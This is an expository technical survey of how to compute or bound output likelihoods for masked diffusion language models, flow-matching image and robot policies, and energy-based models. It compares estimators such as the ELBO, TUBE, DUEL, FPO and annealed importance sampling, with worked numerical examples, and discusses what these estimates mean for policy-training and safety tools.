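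d2 also includes a way to get all the token probabilities along a recorded path from a single pass. It adds a masked copy of every token and restricts the network's attention so that each copy sees only the tokens placed before it. This is exact for models that also generate under the same restriction, and some recent models have been built to do so. LLaDA was not. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct's replies to school mathematics problems, the true average was −0.128 nats per token, while the one-pass estimate was −3.051. That is the difference between a typical token probability of 0.88 and one of 0.05, and over 256 tokens it adds up to 748 nats.

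### Bounds from both sides

The block model with four tokens per block is a useful test because each block has only 24 one-at-a-time orders. Ivanov and colleagues computed all of them to get the exact random-order likelihood, which gave a perplexity of 18.46, compared with 21.36 from the ELBO. The ELBO's error is about 0.15 nats per token, or 37 nats over 256 tokens. The per-token error is seven times the 0.02 that Li and colleagues measured between a training engine and a quantized inference engine.

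It also changed the comparison with an ordinary autoregressive language model, which had a perplexity of 17.54. Based on the ELBO, the diffusion model's perplexity appeared 3.8 points higher, but the real difference was 0.9.

Averaging a text's probabilities along $K$ random orders before taking the logarithm tightens the ELBO. In the two-word example, the resulting lower bound corresponds to 0.20 with one order and 0.224 with two, and it approaches 0.25 as $K$ grows. However, each order has to be followed to its end, with a pass for every step.

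An upper bound would show how much the lower bound misses. Wang and colleagues base theirs, in SPG, on the Rényi bound, which raises the probabilities to a power $\beta \ge 1$ before averaging:

$$\log p(x) \le \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[p(x \mid \sigma)^{\beta}\right]$$

For model A and $\beta = 2$, the right-hand side gives a probability of 0.29, which is indeed above 0.25. SPG's training method "sandwiches" the likelihood by raising the lower bound for good replies and lowering the upper bound for bad ones.

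The value SPG computes is not a reliable upper bound, because Wang and colleagues take two shortcuts. They drop a constant from the full formula for masked diffusion. The constant doesn't depend on the network's weights, so dropping it has no effect on training updates, but the result can then lie below the true log-likelihood. They also estimate the average from a few random samples and then take the logarithm, which biases the result downwards. With a single random order, the Rényi estimate for model A is 0.4 half of the time and 0.1 the other half. The average of the logarithms is $\log 0.2$, which is the ELBO rather than an upper bound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but keep the formula because an unbiased, looser version worked less well in training.

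TUBE avoids the bias by replacing the logarithm with a straight line that touches its curve at a guess $\psi(x)$:

$$\log p(x) \le \log \psi(x) + \frac{p(x) - \psi(x)}{\psi(x)}$$

The bound is linear in the estimate of $p(x)$, so noise in the estimate averages out. The result is therefore an upper bound on average, however few orders one samples, though a single estimate can still be too low. The bound is tight only if the guess is good. For model A, a guess of 0.2 gives 0.257, close to the true 0.25, but a guess of 0.1 gives 0.45. The average of the model's own probabilities along a separate set of random orders worked best as the guess. Guesses from an autoregressive model trained on the same data were clearly worse.

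The next table shows the results on web text. Perplexity falls as likelihood rises, so the ELBO and the many-order average give upper bounds on perplexity, and TUBE gives a lower bound.

| Tokens per block | ELBO | Average over many orders | TUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at most 21.36 | 18.46 (exact, all 24 orders) | at least 17.74 |
| 8 | at most 22.18 | at most 19.24 (64 orders) | at least 18.67 |
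| 16 | at most 22.81 | at most 19.30 (128 orders) | at least 18.47 |

All the TUBE limits are above 17.54, so the autoregressive baseline does assign a higher likelihood to this text. Two older upper-bound estimators failed the test with blocks of four, giving lower limits of 18.55 and 18.76 for a perplexity known to be 18.46.

Ivanov and colleagues' interval is thus narrow enough for averages over a large test set, but still wide for a single reply. With blocks of eight, the two limits differ by 0.03 nats per token. Over 256 tokens that is 7.7 nats, or a factor of about 2,200 in the likelihood.

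TUBE is also hard to use for models that don't generate text in blocks. The likelihood of a whole text is a product of hundreds of factors, so the guess $\psi(x)$ can easily be wrong by many nats. If the guess is 10 nats too low, $p(x)/\psi(x)$ is about 22,000, and the upper bound on the log-likelihood is too high by roughly 22,000 nats.

### Replaying the order that the sampler uses

All of these bounds concern a sampler that picks positions at random. According to Turok and colleagues, no large masked diffusion model they know of produces its headline results that way, because random filling lowers quality. Most fill in the positions where the network is most confident, which is a fixed rule that DUEL can replay. At each step, DUEL runs the network on the tokens revealed so far, applies the rule to find the next positions, adds up the log-probabilities of the text's actual tokens there,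 and reveals those tokens. The result is exact even when the rule fills in several positions at once, because the sampler draws those tokens independently.

Samplers that use the same weights differ greatly on this measure. Turok and colleagues scored 1,000 web texts with a 110-million-parameter model that writes blocks of 16 tokens. The *margin* rule in the table picks the positions where the gap between the network's top two candidates is largest.

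| Tokens filled in per pass | Left to right | Most confident first | Largest margin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 109.0 | 67.2 | 57.7 |
| 8 | 240.3 | 165.5 | 141.3 |

The ELBO gives a perplexity of 23.5 for every cell, since it doesn't depend on the sampler. This is slightly pessimistic for the top row and far too optimistic for the others. With eight tokens per pass, the true log-likelihood is at least 1.8 nats per token below the ELBO, which is supposed to be a lower bound. An engineer who uses the ELBO for a fast sampler therefore can't rely on the direction of the error. Fast sampling may reduce the likelihood less when larger models score their own replies, which they usually predict with much more confidence than text written by people.

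These differences correspond to visible differences in text quality. Turok and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare texts from pairs of samplers. The comparisons showed a clear preference in 14 pairs, and in all 14 the preferred sampler had the lower perplexity under DUEL.

DUEL also lowers the estimate of how much training compute a masked diffusion model needs to match an autoregressive model's loss, from 15.9 times as much as the autoregressive model under the ELBO to 9.4 times. The loss is only 0.07 nats per token lower with DUEL, but loss falls so slowly with compute that this small correction corresponds to a large difference in compute. The 9.4 estimate applies to scoring from left to right, one token at a time, which is not how these models usually generate text.

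A poor approximation of the likelihood makes even ranking, its least demanding use, less accurate. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option with the highest likelihood. Turok and colleagues scored six such tests with LLaDA-8B, using the ELBO with 128 random draws and DUEL with two rules. DUEL improved accuracy on all six. The largest gain was on reading comprehension questions from the American law school admission test, where left-to-right scoring raised accuracy from 55.4% to 65.1%. The most-confident-first rule reached 60.2% on those questions, and its largest gain on any test was 4.9 points. Both rules give exact likelihoods, so the difference between their results comes from scoring different policies. The tests all had options averaging about 18 tokens or more, because the choice of order matters little for short answers.

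The ELBO's results also depend on the number of draws. With only one, it did no better than chance on three of the six tests. On the reading comprehension questions it scored 43.9% with 32 draws, while DUEL needed only about 21 passes per option. For long texts, DUEL is slower. It takes 1,024 passes for a 1,024-token text, which for one small model was 1,328 times slower than a single-draw ELBO. Block models can reuse earlier computations, which reduced the slowdown to about 60 times.

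### Path likelihoods

Developers who record the order in which a model filled in a reply's positions can also score the reply along that path. The full path likelihood includes the probability of choosing each position as well as the probability of each token. If the order is uniformly random, the position part is $1/L!$ for every path through a reply of $L$ tokens, so it cancels in a comparison of two policies, but it doesn't cancel if each policy picks positions by its own confidence.

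For example, suppose the old policy fills in a two-word text from left to right and gives it a probability of 0.4. Training makes the network more confident about the second word, so it now fills in the text from right to left. It gives the text a probability of 0.1 in this order and would have given it 0.3 in the old order. Multiplying token probabilities along the old order gives a ratio of $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. Replaying each policy's own order with DUEL gives the true ratio, $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$.

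In d2, Wang and colleagues use only the token probabilities along the old path. They describe the result as approximate after the first update, but acceptable while the old and updated policies remain close. A KL penalty or an update limit can keep them close, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on a safeguard that itself uses the estimate.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Passes per text | Direction of the error | Main assumption |
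|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1 | Too low on average over the policy's own replies | Tokens depend only on the prompt |
| Path in $N$ segments | $N$ | Can go either way; shrinks as $N$ grows | A recorded path; predictions change little within a segment |
| ELBO | One per draw, often 128 | Too low on average for random orders; either way for other samplers | One token at a time, in random order |
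| Average over $K$ orders | One per step for each order | Too low on average; shrinks as $K$ grows | Random orders |
| SPG's upper estimate | One per draw | Unknown after the constant is dropped | Only training updates matter |
| TUBE | One per step for each order, plus the guess | Too high on average | A good guess; in practice, small blocks |
| Path likelihood | One per step | Too low if it includes the choice of positions; otherwise either way | A recorded path |
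| DUEL | One per step | None, apart from rounding | A fixed rule for positions; no later edits |

### Random positions and edited tokens

DUEL can handle a rule that chooses positions by comparing the network's current predictions with its previous ones, since replaying the text reproduces both. But if a sampler picks positions at random, even with a preference for confident ones, the likelihood is again a sum over all the orders in which the positions could be filled. Enumerating these orders is feasible for blocks of four, but a block of 16 has about 21 trillion.

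Some samplers that look deterministic have hidden randomness. In SPG's training runs, the sampler draws a candidate token for every masked position in the current block and keeps the two with the highest probability. Confidence here is the probability of the drawn token, not of the network's most probable token. Suppose a simplified sampler keeps one word at a time. For the first word, the network gives "Never" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and for the second it gives two candidates 0.5 each. If the sampler draws "Never", it keeps it, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If it draws "Sure", it keeps the second word instead and redraws the first in the next step. Assuming that the second word doesn't change the probabilities for the first, the reply starts with "Sure" only $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. A replay that always fills the position with the highest top probability first would give 40%. Anyone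 who wants an exact likelihood has to check the sampler's code, because "most confident first" can describe either rule.

DUEL uses the network's unadjusted probabilities, so the engineer also has to account for temperature and top-p sampling, as with autoregressive models, by applying them during the replay. Rounding may also matter more than it does for autoregressive models, because a tiny numerical difference can reverse the order in which two positions with almost equal confidence are filled. The network's input then differs in every later pass until both are filled.

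Editing, as in LLaDA2.1, breaks the method even when the rule for positions is fixed, because the final text doesn't show which tokens the model overwrote. Suppose a model starts with "Never" or "Always" with equal probability and then adds "mix" with a probability of 0.8. It then changes "Always mix" to "Never mix" 60% of the time, but doesn't edit "Never mix". The direct route to "Never mix" has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The route through "Always" adds $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the likelihood is 0.64.

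Replaying the final text covers only the direct route. The resulting 0.40 is a valid lower bound here because the model never edits "Never mix". In general, the calculation must also include the probability that the model leaves each token alone, or the result can be too high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single overwritten position allows up to 100,000 histories, and each additional one multiplies that number by up to 100,000 again. Developers can log every edit and compute the path likelihood of replies their own system generates. Text from another model comes with no such log, so they would have to guess how their model might have produced it.

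## Can likelihood be computed for image generators and robot policies?

Flow-matching models have an exact formula for the likelihood of an output, and the same formula works for most continuous diffusion models. When speed doesn't matter, engineers can evaluate it almost exactly for a robot action that consists of a few dozen numbers. For an image, they usually get a noisy estimate that takes far more computation than generating the image. Developers who need likelihoods at every training update therefore mostly use one of two substitutes that need less computation, either the likelihood of the path that led to the output or the change in the model's training loss.

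### From noise to output and back

A flow-matching model's velocity field, $dx/dt = v(x,t)$, carries a starting point $x_0$ from a bell curve to an output $x_1$ at time 1. The change-of-variables formula gives the output's log-density:

$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt$$

The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ is the sum of the rates at which each velocity component changes along its own coordinate. It is positive where neighbouring points move apart, which lowers the probability density, and negative where they move closer together, which raises it.

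The one-dimensional field $v = -kx$ pulls every point towards zero. Its divergence is $-k$ everywhere, so the log-density rises by $k$ over one unit of time. With $k = 0.69$, every point ends up at half its original distance from zero, so the same probability occupies half the width and the density doubles. A point that starts at 1, where the bell curve has a density of 0.242, ends at 0.5 with a density of 0.484. To score an output that came from elsewhere, one runs the equation backwards from the output to its noise and adds up the divergence along the way.

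Diffusion models fit the same scheme. Their networks learn the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the short formula that turns a score into a velocity. The resulting *probability-flow equation* uses no randomness after the starting point.

### Estimating the divergence with random probes

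Computing the divergence exactly takes one derivative per coordinate at every step, and each derivative takes about as much computation as running the network once. In *FALCON* (Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025), an accurate solver needed 200 to 265 network runs for small molecules. With 200 steps, a 512-by-512 colour image in pixel form would require 157 million derivatives.

The Hutchinson estimator replaces them with random probes. Let $J$ be the matrix of all the derivatives of the velocity, so that the divergence is the sum of its diagonal. One draws a vector $\epsilon$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss and computes $J\epsilon$, the change in velocity when the point shifts slightly in that direction. Standard software does this in a single operation, without building $J$. Multiplying each entry of the result by the matching entry of $\epsilon$ and adding up gives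 the estimate $\epsilon^\top J \epsilon$. For example, suppose that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true divergence is $-3$. The probe $(1, 1)$ gives $-1 + 3 + 1 - 2 = 1$, and the probe $(1, -1)$ gives $-1 - 3 - 1 - 2 = -7$. The other two possible probes repeat these values, so the average is $-3$, but every estimate is off by 4. The error comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries, which describe how one coordinate affects another, and a large network has many of them. OuYang and colleagues warn that keeping the precision constant may take computation that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. More elaborate estimators reduce the noise, and *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) proves a variance bound for one of them. The bound's main term falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of probes, while the variance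 of plain averaging falls only as the inverse of that number. OuYang and colleagues say that such techniques have not become mainstream.

### Step size and the choice of sampler

Computers follow the flow in finite steps, which adds a second error. Suppose $k = 1$ in the one-dimensional example and the sampler takes ten equal steps. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, which raises the log-density by $-\log 0.9 = 0.1054$, for a total of 1.054. Adding up the divergence over the same ten steps gives 1, an error of 0.054. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium represents a 512-by-512 picture by 65,536 numbers, and if each behaved this way, the error would be about 3,500 nats. This error would be the same for every output and would cancel in a comparison of two policies with the same $k$. But if training raised $k$ to 1.01, a difference of 73 nats would remain.

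Smaller steps bring the calculation closer to the continuous flow, but generating pictures in ten steps follows a slightly different process. An alternative is to calculate the likelihood from the generation steps themselves. Each step is a fixed function, and if it never sends two points to the same place, the determinant of its matrix of derivatives gives the exact change in density (0.9 per step in the example). Rehman and colleagues do this for models with 4 to 16 steps. They add a training term that encourages the steps to be reversible, but say they cannot efficiently guarantee that the likelihoods are correct. For a robot policy with 30 joint commands and ten steps, the derivatives would take about 300 network runs per action. That is practical for auditing recorded actions, but hardly for a training loop that scores millions of them.

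The third error arises when the likelihood is computed from an equation that is easy to evaluate but is not the sampler in use. Many diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step. They produce the same distribution as the probability-flow equation only if the network has learned the score perfectly, so with a real network the computed likelihood belongs to a slightly different policy. Guidance, which pushes each step towards the prompt, also changes the policy. Partly for this reason, Choi, Zhu and colleagues left guidance out of their training runs in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026).

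### Measured errors

*Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces* (Bjare, Lattner and Widmer, 2025) measured probe noise in models of music. Compared with an estimate from 32 probes, the average error was 10.9% of the typical log-likelihood with one probe, 5.7% with four and 3.3% with sixteen. A very coarse solver setting shifted one model's estimates by 4.4% on average, but had no such effect on a model trained to follow straighter paths. These errors are small for the paper's purpose, which was to plot how surprising a piece of music is, but they would be enormous in an importance ratio. If the log-likelihood is −1,000 nats, a 3.3% error is 33 nats, which changes the ratio by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{14}$. Using the same probes for both policies should cancel part of this error.

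Computed likelihoods are much more accurate in few dimensions. For a model of galaxy properties, *pop-cosmos* (2024) reports a median numerical error of about 0.6% in the density itself, with 95% of cases below 2.1%.

None of these figures comes from a comparison with a known true density. *Diffusion Density Estimators* (Premkumar, 2024) makes that comparison with diffusion models trained on mixtures of bell curves, whose densities have a simple formula. The probability-flow equation needed 1,000 probes to match the accuracy of another method, which averages a version of the training loss over 100,000 random draws per point. The models' densities became less accurate as the number of dimensions increased. But this test mixes two errors, since the model may have learned the wrong density and the estimator may also misreport the model's density. Only the second error matters for a safety tool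 that compares policies. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) isolates it by using synthetic data with exactly known scores. Even a single probe did almost as well as exact densities, except for the largest changes to the model. However, the task was to predict how a model's samples shift after a small change, which tolerates more error than estimating a ratio does.

The most relevant check for importance weighting comes from climate science. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) steered a diffusion model of the atmosphere towards tropical cyclones near Miami, which made the cyclones about ten times as frequent. They then used the probability-flow equation to compute the ratio of each generated state's likelihood without steering to its likelihood with steering, and weighted the storms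 by that ratio. The result agreed with simple counts from about 4,700 unsteered samples, within one standard error for the three strictest definitions of a storm and within two for the loosest. The ratios were therefore right on average, but they varied a lot between samples, so much so under strong steering that the team cut the steering strength to a tenth. For the strictest definition, the relative uncertainty was 34%, compared with 41% for counting. Each weighted sample took 33 times as much computation as an ordinary one, while drawing about one and a half times as many ordinary samples would have brought the same improvement.

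Rehman and colleagues found approximate divergences too inaccurate for molecular simulation. Several groups now train networks to predict the change in log-density directly. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) uses random probes to train such a predictor. OuYang and colleagues reduced the training noise by up to a factor of 100 by avoiding these probes. The prediction takes only a few network runs, but it is itself a surrogate likelihood, and developers who fine-tune the policy would have to retrain the predictor too.

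### Scoring the path

A sampler that adds noise at every step offers a way around the divergence. From the current point it computes a mean $\mu$ and then draws the next point from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ around this mean. If a system has recorded the path $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, the log-ratio of two policies along it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_i - \mu_{\text{old}}(x_{i-1})\|^2 - \|x_i - \mu_{\text{new}}(x_{i-1})\|^2}{2s^2}$$

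Computing the path's likelihood takes one network run per step for each policy and no derivatives. The result is exact for the path, but using it in place of the output's likelihood is an assumption. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, object that the two likelihoods are not equivalent, since many paths can lead to the same action. For importance weighting, the substitution is still valid on average, because averaging the path ratio over all the ways the old policy reaches an output gives the output's true ratio. However, it adds noise to each weight. The KL divergence between paths can also be much larger than the divergence between outputs.

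The overstatement can become extreme when the sampler adds little noise. If training moves the mean of one step by 0.1, the KL divergence for that step is $0.1^2/(2s^2)$. That is 0.02 for $s = 0.5$, but 2 for $s = 0.05$ and 50 for $s = 0.01$. With no noise, it is infinite, even if the final images look the same. Methods that rely on path likelihoods therefore can't use the fast deterministic samplers that most people prefer for generating images.

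### Using the training loss as a likelihood

Flow matching trains a network by mixing an example $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$, so that $x_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$, and asking it to predict the direction $a - \epsilon$. The loss $L(a)$ is the average squared error over random times and noise. Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), which McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, plugs the change in this loss into PPO in place of the true importance ratio:

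$$\hat{r} = \exp\left(L_{\text{old}}(a) - L_{\text{new}}(a)\right)$$

FPO treats an action as having become more likely if the new policy predicts the path to it with a lower loss than the old policy did. This is justified because, with the right weighting of the times $t$, the loss equals the negative ELBO plus a constant. The FPO ratio is then the true likelihood ratio multiplied by an error factor, which comes from the change in the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, as with masked diffusion models.

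The weighting matters a great deal, as a case with known densities shows. Suppose that the old policy draws actions from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that training moves the mean to 0.5, and that the recorded action is 1. For networks that have learned the ideal velocity fields, one can work out the average losses by hand:

| Method | Log-ratio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.375 | 1.45 |
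| Error in the velocity, all times weighted equally | 0.589 | 1.80 |
| Error in the implied noise, all times weighted equally | 0.080 | 1.08 |
| Error in the velocity, weighted by $t/(1-t)$ as in the ELBO | 0.375 | 1.45 |

Both equally weighted losses get the direction of the log-ratio right, but one inflates it by 57% and the other shrinks it by almost four fifths. When McAllister and colleagues tested both versions on ten simulated control tasks, the noise version reached an average reward of 759, compared with 664 for the velocity version. They suspect the noise version did better because the scale of the noise doesn't depend on the scale of the actions. A true ratio doesn't depend on that scale either, so the velocity loss, which changes with the units of the action, cannot be a calibrated log-ratio in general.

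They also varied the number of random draws per action. The average reward was 692 with one draw, 731 with four and 759 with eight, compared with 668 for PPO with an ordinary Gaussian policy. The standard errors are around 50, so the order of neighbouring values is uncertain. A single draw overestimates the ratio on average because the noise is exponentiated, but it was enough for training. Premkumar's density estimates used 100,000 draws, in at most a few more dimensions than the simplest actions in these tasks.

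*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that an action's density rises when its loss falls. The method only needs the order of the densities to be right, and it rescales the loss changes in each batch to a standard spread before turning them into ratios. This keeps the ratios numerically stable, but an update ten times as large would produce the same ratios, so they no longer measure how far the policy has moved.

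Without rescaling, the ratio can jump. In *ReFPO*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) count how often the loss for an action changes by more than 3, which corresponds to a ratio above 20 or below 1/20. On three control tasks, drops in FPO's reward coincided with large spikes in the ratio. Yi and colleagues found FPO unstable on four simulated walking robots with every combination of settings they tried. Their version, FPO++, computes and clips a separate ratio for each random draw. For actions that turned out worse than expected, it also pulls the ratio back if it moves too far. This discourages large increases in the loss, which helps keep the ELBO's gap stable. FPO++ policies worked on two physical humanoid robots. But in a lifting task with rare rewards, pulling the ratio back cut the final success rate from 73% to 7%.

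### The 2026 comparison of estimators

Choi and colleagues compared path likelihoods with loss-based ones by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow prompts about objects, colours and positions. They measured success with GenEval, an automatic test on which the model scored 0.24 without guidance before this training. The results below are for one of their training objectives.

| Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval score |
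|---|---|---|
| Path | Random | 0.92 |
| Path | Random, with guidance | 0.95 |
| Training loss | Random | 0.90 |
| Training loss | Deterministic | 0.96 |

The final scores are close, but the speeds differ more. With the deterministic sampler, the loss-based method reached 0.95 about 4.7 times as fast as FlowGRPO, an earlier method that uses path likelihoods. With the random sampler, it was only 1.24 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from generating pictures in 10 steps instead of 40. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimator is the dominant factor, but it helps mainly by making the shorter generation possible, since it needs only the finished picture.

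They also tried three weightings of the loss, each with a single random time and with many. Four of the six combinations trained stably. The other two used the ELBO's own weighting, which gives the exact answer in the bell-curve example. It puts very large weights on times close to the finished picture, which probably makes the estimates noisy. The best likelihood estimate in theory was thus the worst for training, and a high reward is poor evidence that a surrogate's ratios are accurate. McAllister and colleagues list the lack of an established way to estimate KL divergence among FPO's limitations.

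### Units, pre-processing and compressed images

Even an exact density depends on the choice of coordinates, including their units. A density of 0.8 per metre for a robot's position is 0.008 per centimetre, so the log-density falls by 4.6 nats for each coordinate converted. For a 512-by-512 colour image, switching from pixel values between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 255 lowers the log-density by 4.4 million nats. The ratio of two policies' densities doesn't change as long as both use the same units.

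Pre-processing that stretches some values more than others can also change which output has the higher density. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a program stores the square of the brightness instead, the dark value gets nine times the density of the bright one. A threshold on log-density, such as an anomaly detector might use, is therefore valid only for the pre-processing that was in place when the threshold was chosen.

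Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, use a network to produce a compressed code and a separate decoder to turn that code into a picture. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the code, not the picture. Several codes may decode to pictures that nobody can tell apart, and the decoder can reach only a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values, so the picture has no ordinary density in that space. The compression can also distort the scores. Bjare and colleagues found that their audio encoder compresses silence into a tiny region, which gave silent passages extremely high densities. They had to trim silence from the recordings, and they caution that their figures are not comparable with earlier ones from another version of the encoder.

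Codes are less of a problem when the two policies being compared share a decoder. As with hidden reasoning, an exact KL divergence between their codes can overstate the change in the final outputs but cannot understate it. If developers also retrain the decoder, comparing codes misses the changes due to the new decoder.

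## What can be done with an energy-based model whose probabilities are unnormalised?

An energy-based model gives an output's energy in a single run of the network, so only the normalising constant $Z$ is missing. Some comparisons don't need $Z$, and tools that use only those comparisons give exact results. All other tools need an estimate of $Z$, and the standard estimates tend to make outputs look more probable than they are.

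### Four actions and their energies

Suppose that a robot is approaching a person and has four possible actions. Its policy is $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all four:

| Action | Energy $E$ | $e^{-E}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1.000 | 0.644 |
| Slow down | 1 | 0.368 | 0.237 |
| Swerve | 2 | 0.135 | 0.087 |
| Carry on | 3 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

Here $Z$ is about 1.553. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) studied 40-token continuations in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, for which the sum would have about $10^{188}$ terms. Each new prompt or situation also has its own $Z$.

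### When the constant cancels

Stopping is $e^{3} \approx 20$ times as probable as carrying on, whatever the value of $Z$. Adding 5 to all four energies changes $Z$ but not the robot's behaviour.

We can test whether a calculation based on energies needs $Z$ by adding an arbitrary constant to the energies, using a different constant for each combination of policy and situation. If the result changes, the calculation needs $Z$.

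The KL divergence cannot be calculated correctly if the normalising constant $Z$ is ignored. Suppose the new policy is a copy of the reference model with 5 subtracted from every energy. The two behave identically, so the true divergence is zero, but an engineer who ignores $Z$ gets a log-ratio of 5 for every action and therefore a divergence of 5. If 5 is added instead, the result is −5, which is impossible because a KL divergence is never negative.

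Real training changes the energies unevenly. If it lowers the energy of "carry on" from 3 to 1, $Z$ rises to 1.871 and the probability of carrying on rises from 0.032 to 0.197. The true importance ratio is 6.1, while the ratio computed from the energies alone is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The energy of "stop" hasn't changed, so its ratio computed from the energies alone is 1, but its probability has fallen from 0.644 to 0.534, a true ratio of 0.83.

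Energies from different situations cannot be compared either. An energy of 3 corresponds to a probability of 3% in the table, but 25% in a situation where all four actions have an energy of 3. Entropy equals the average energy plus $\log Z$, which for the table is $0.507 + 0.440 \approx 0.95$, so the average energy alone does not measure how spread out the probabilities are.

| Safety tool | What it compares | Does $Z$ cancel? |
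|---|---|---|
| Choice among candidate answers | Outputs of one policy for one prompt | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Inputs, all scored by one model with a single $Z$ | Yes |
| KL penalty | Two policies | No |
| Ratio clipping | Two policies | No; all ratios for a prompt are off by the same factor |
| Off-policy evaluation | Two policies, usually in many situations | Only if all records come from one situation |
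| Estimate of a rare, harmful output | One output with all the others | No |
| Entropy | The whole distribution | No |

The exception for off-policy evaluation works because dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights removes any factor they share. It doesn't work for records from different situations, because their weights don't share a factor.

### Annealed importance sampling

A direct way to estimate $Z$ is to draw outputs from a simple distribution $q$ and average $e^{-E(x)}/q(x)$. If $q$ picks each of the four actions with probability 1/4, the possible values are 4, 1.47, 0.54 and 0.20, and their average is 1.553. But in a large space, low-energy outputs make up nearly all of $Z$, and almost no random draw lands on one.

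Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaces this single jump with many small ones. With a uniform starting distribution, each run goes as follows:

1. Draw a random output and set the run's weight to the known constant of the starting distribution (4 in the example, since each of the four actions counts as 1).
2. Switch on a small part of the energy, by raising a multiplier $\beta$ from 0 towards 1. If $\beta$ rises by $\Delta$, multiply the weight by $e^{-\Delta E(x)}$ for the current output $x$.
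3. Change the output by a few random moves that favour low energy. The rule for accepting moves must leave the distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$ unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\beta$ reaches 1. The final weight is one estimate of $Z$, and the average over many runs is the result.

For example, suppose a two-stage run starts at "swerve". Switching on half the energy multiplies the weight by $e^{-1}$. A random move then leads to "slow down", where switching on the other half multiplies the weight by $e^{-0.5}$. The estimate is $4 \times e^{-1.5} \approx 0.89$. A run that stays at "stop" gives an estimate of 4.

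The average over infinitely many runs is exactly $Z$. Neal points out in *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* that this is true even if there are too few random moves to reach equilibrium at each stage. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) adds that the running weight is also unbiased after every stage. The stage with $\beta = 0.5$ is the same model at a temperature of 2, so one set of runs also provides the constants for higher temperatures.

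According to Neal's analysis, the number of stages needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the efficiency of the direct method falls exponentially. The analysis assumes that the random moves work well at every stage.

An estimate of $Z$ that is right on average still gives a biased log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is $-E(x) - \log Z$, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. With one uniform draw in the four-action example, the average estimate of $\log Z$ is −0.11, while the true value is 0.44, so every action's log-likelihood is too high by 0.55 on average. The ELBO instead underestimates the log-likelihood.

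An underestimate of $Z$ makes an output's probability look too high, which is the safer error when estimating rare harm. Since the estimate of $Z$ is never negative and has the right average, Markov's inequality limits the chance that it exceeds $a$ times the true value to $1/a$. The chance that the estimated probability of a particular harmful output is at least 100 times too low is therefore at most 1%. There is no similar limit on how often it is 100 times too high. This protection does not extend to a KL divergence, which depends on the difference between two estimates of $\log Z$, so errors can make it too high or too low.

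### Running the chain in both directions

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) obtains the missing upper limit by also running the procedure backwards. A reverse run starts from an exact sample of the full model and switches the energy off in stages. Its weight is an unbiased estimate of $1/Z$, so the estimate of $\log Z$ it gives is too high on average. With more stages, the forward and reverse estimates converge. If they agree to within about one nat, the result is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

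An exact sample is hard to get. Grosse and colleagues study models with hidden variables, where $Z$ is the probability of a dataset. They generate the dataset themselves, so the hidden values they used are an exact sample. They know of no way to get an accurate upper bound on $Z$ for real data. Someone who has trained an energy-based model on real text or robot actions usually has no exact sample either.

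Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014), in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing*, instead start the reverse run from the output they want to score. On average, this gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood under a slightly different policy, the one that generates outputs by forward annealing runs. If a product generates outputs this way, that is also the policy its users encounter.

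They tested the method on restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of energy-based network, trained on handwritten digits. One network with 500 hidden units gave these average log-likelihoods, with 100,000 stages per run:

| Starting distribution | Forward estimate | Reverse estimate | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −106.5 | −150.8 | 44.3 |
| Independent pixels with realistic averages | −124.1 | −124.8 | 0.7 |

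With the uniform start, the forward estimate seemed to level off as the number of stages grew, so someone who ran only the forward direction might have accepted it. It overstated the likelihood by a factor of about 40 million compared with the values in the lower row.

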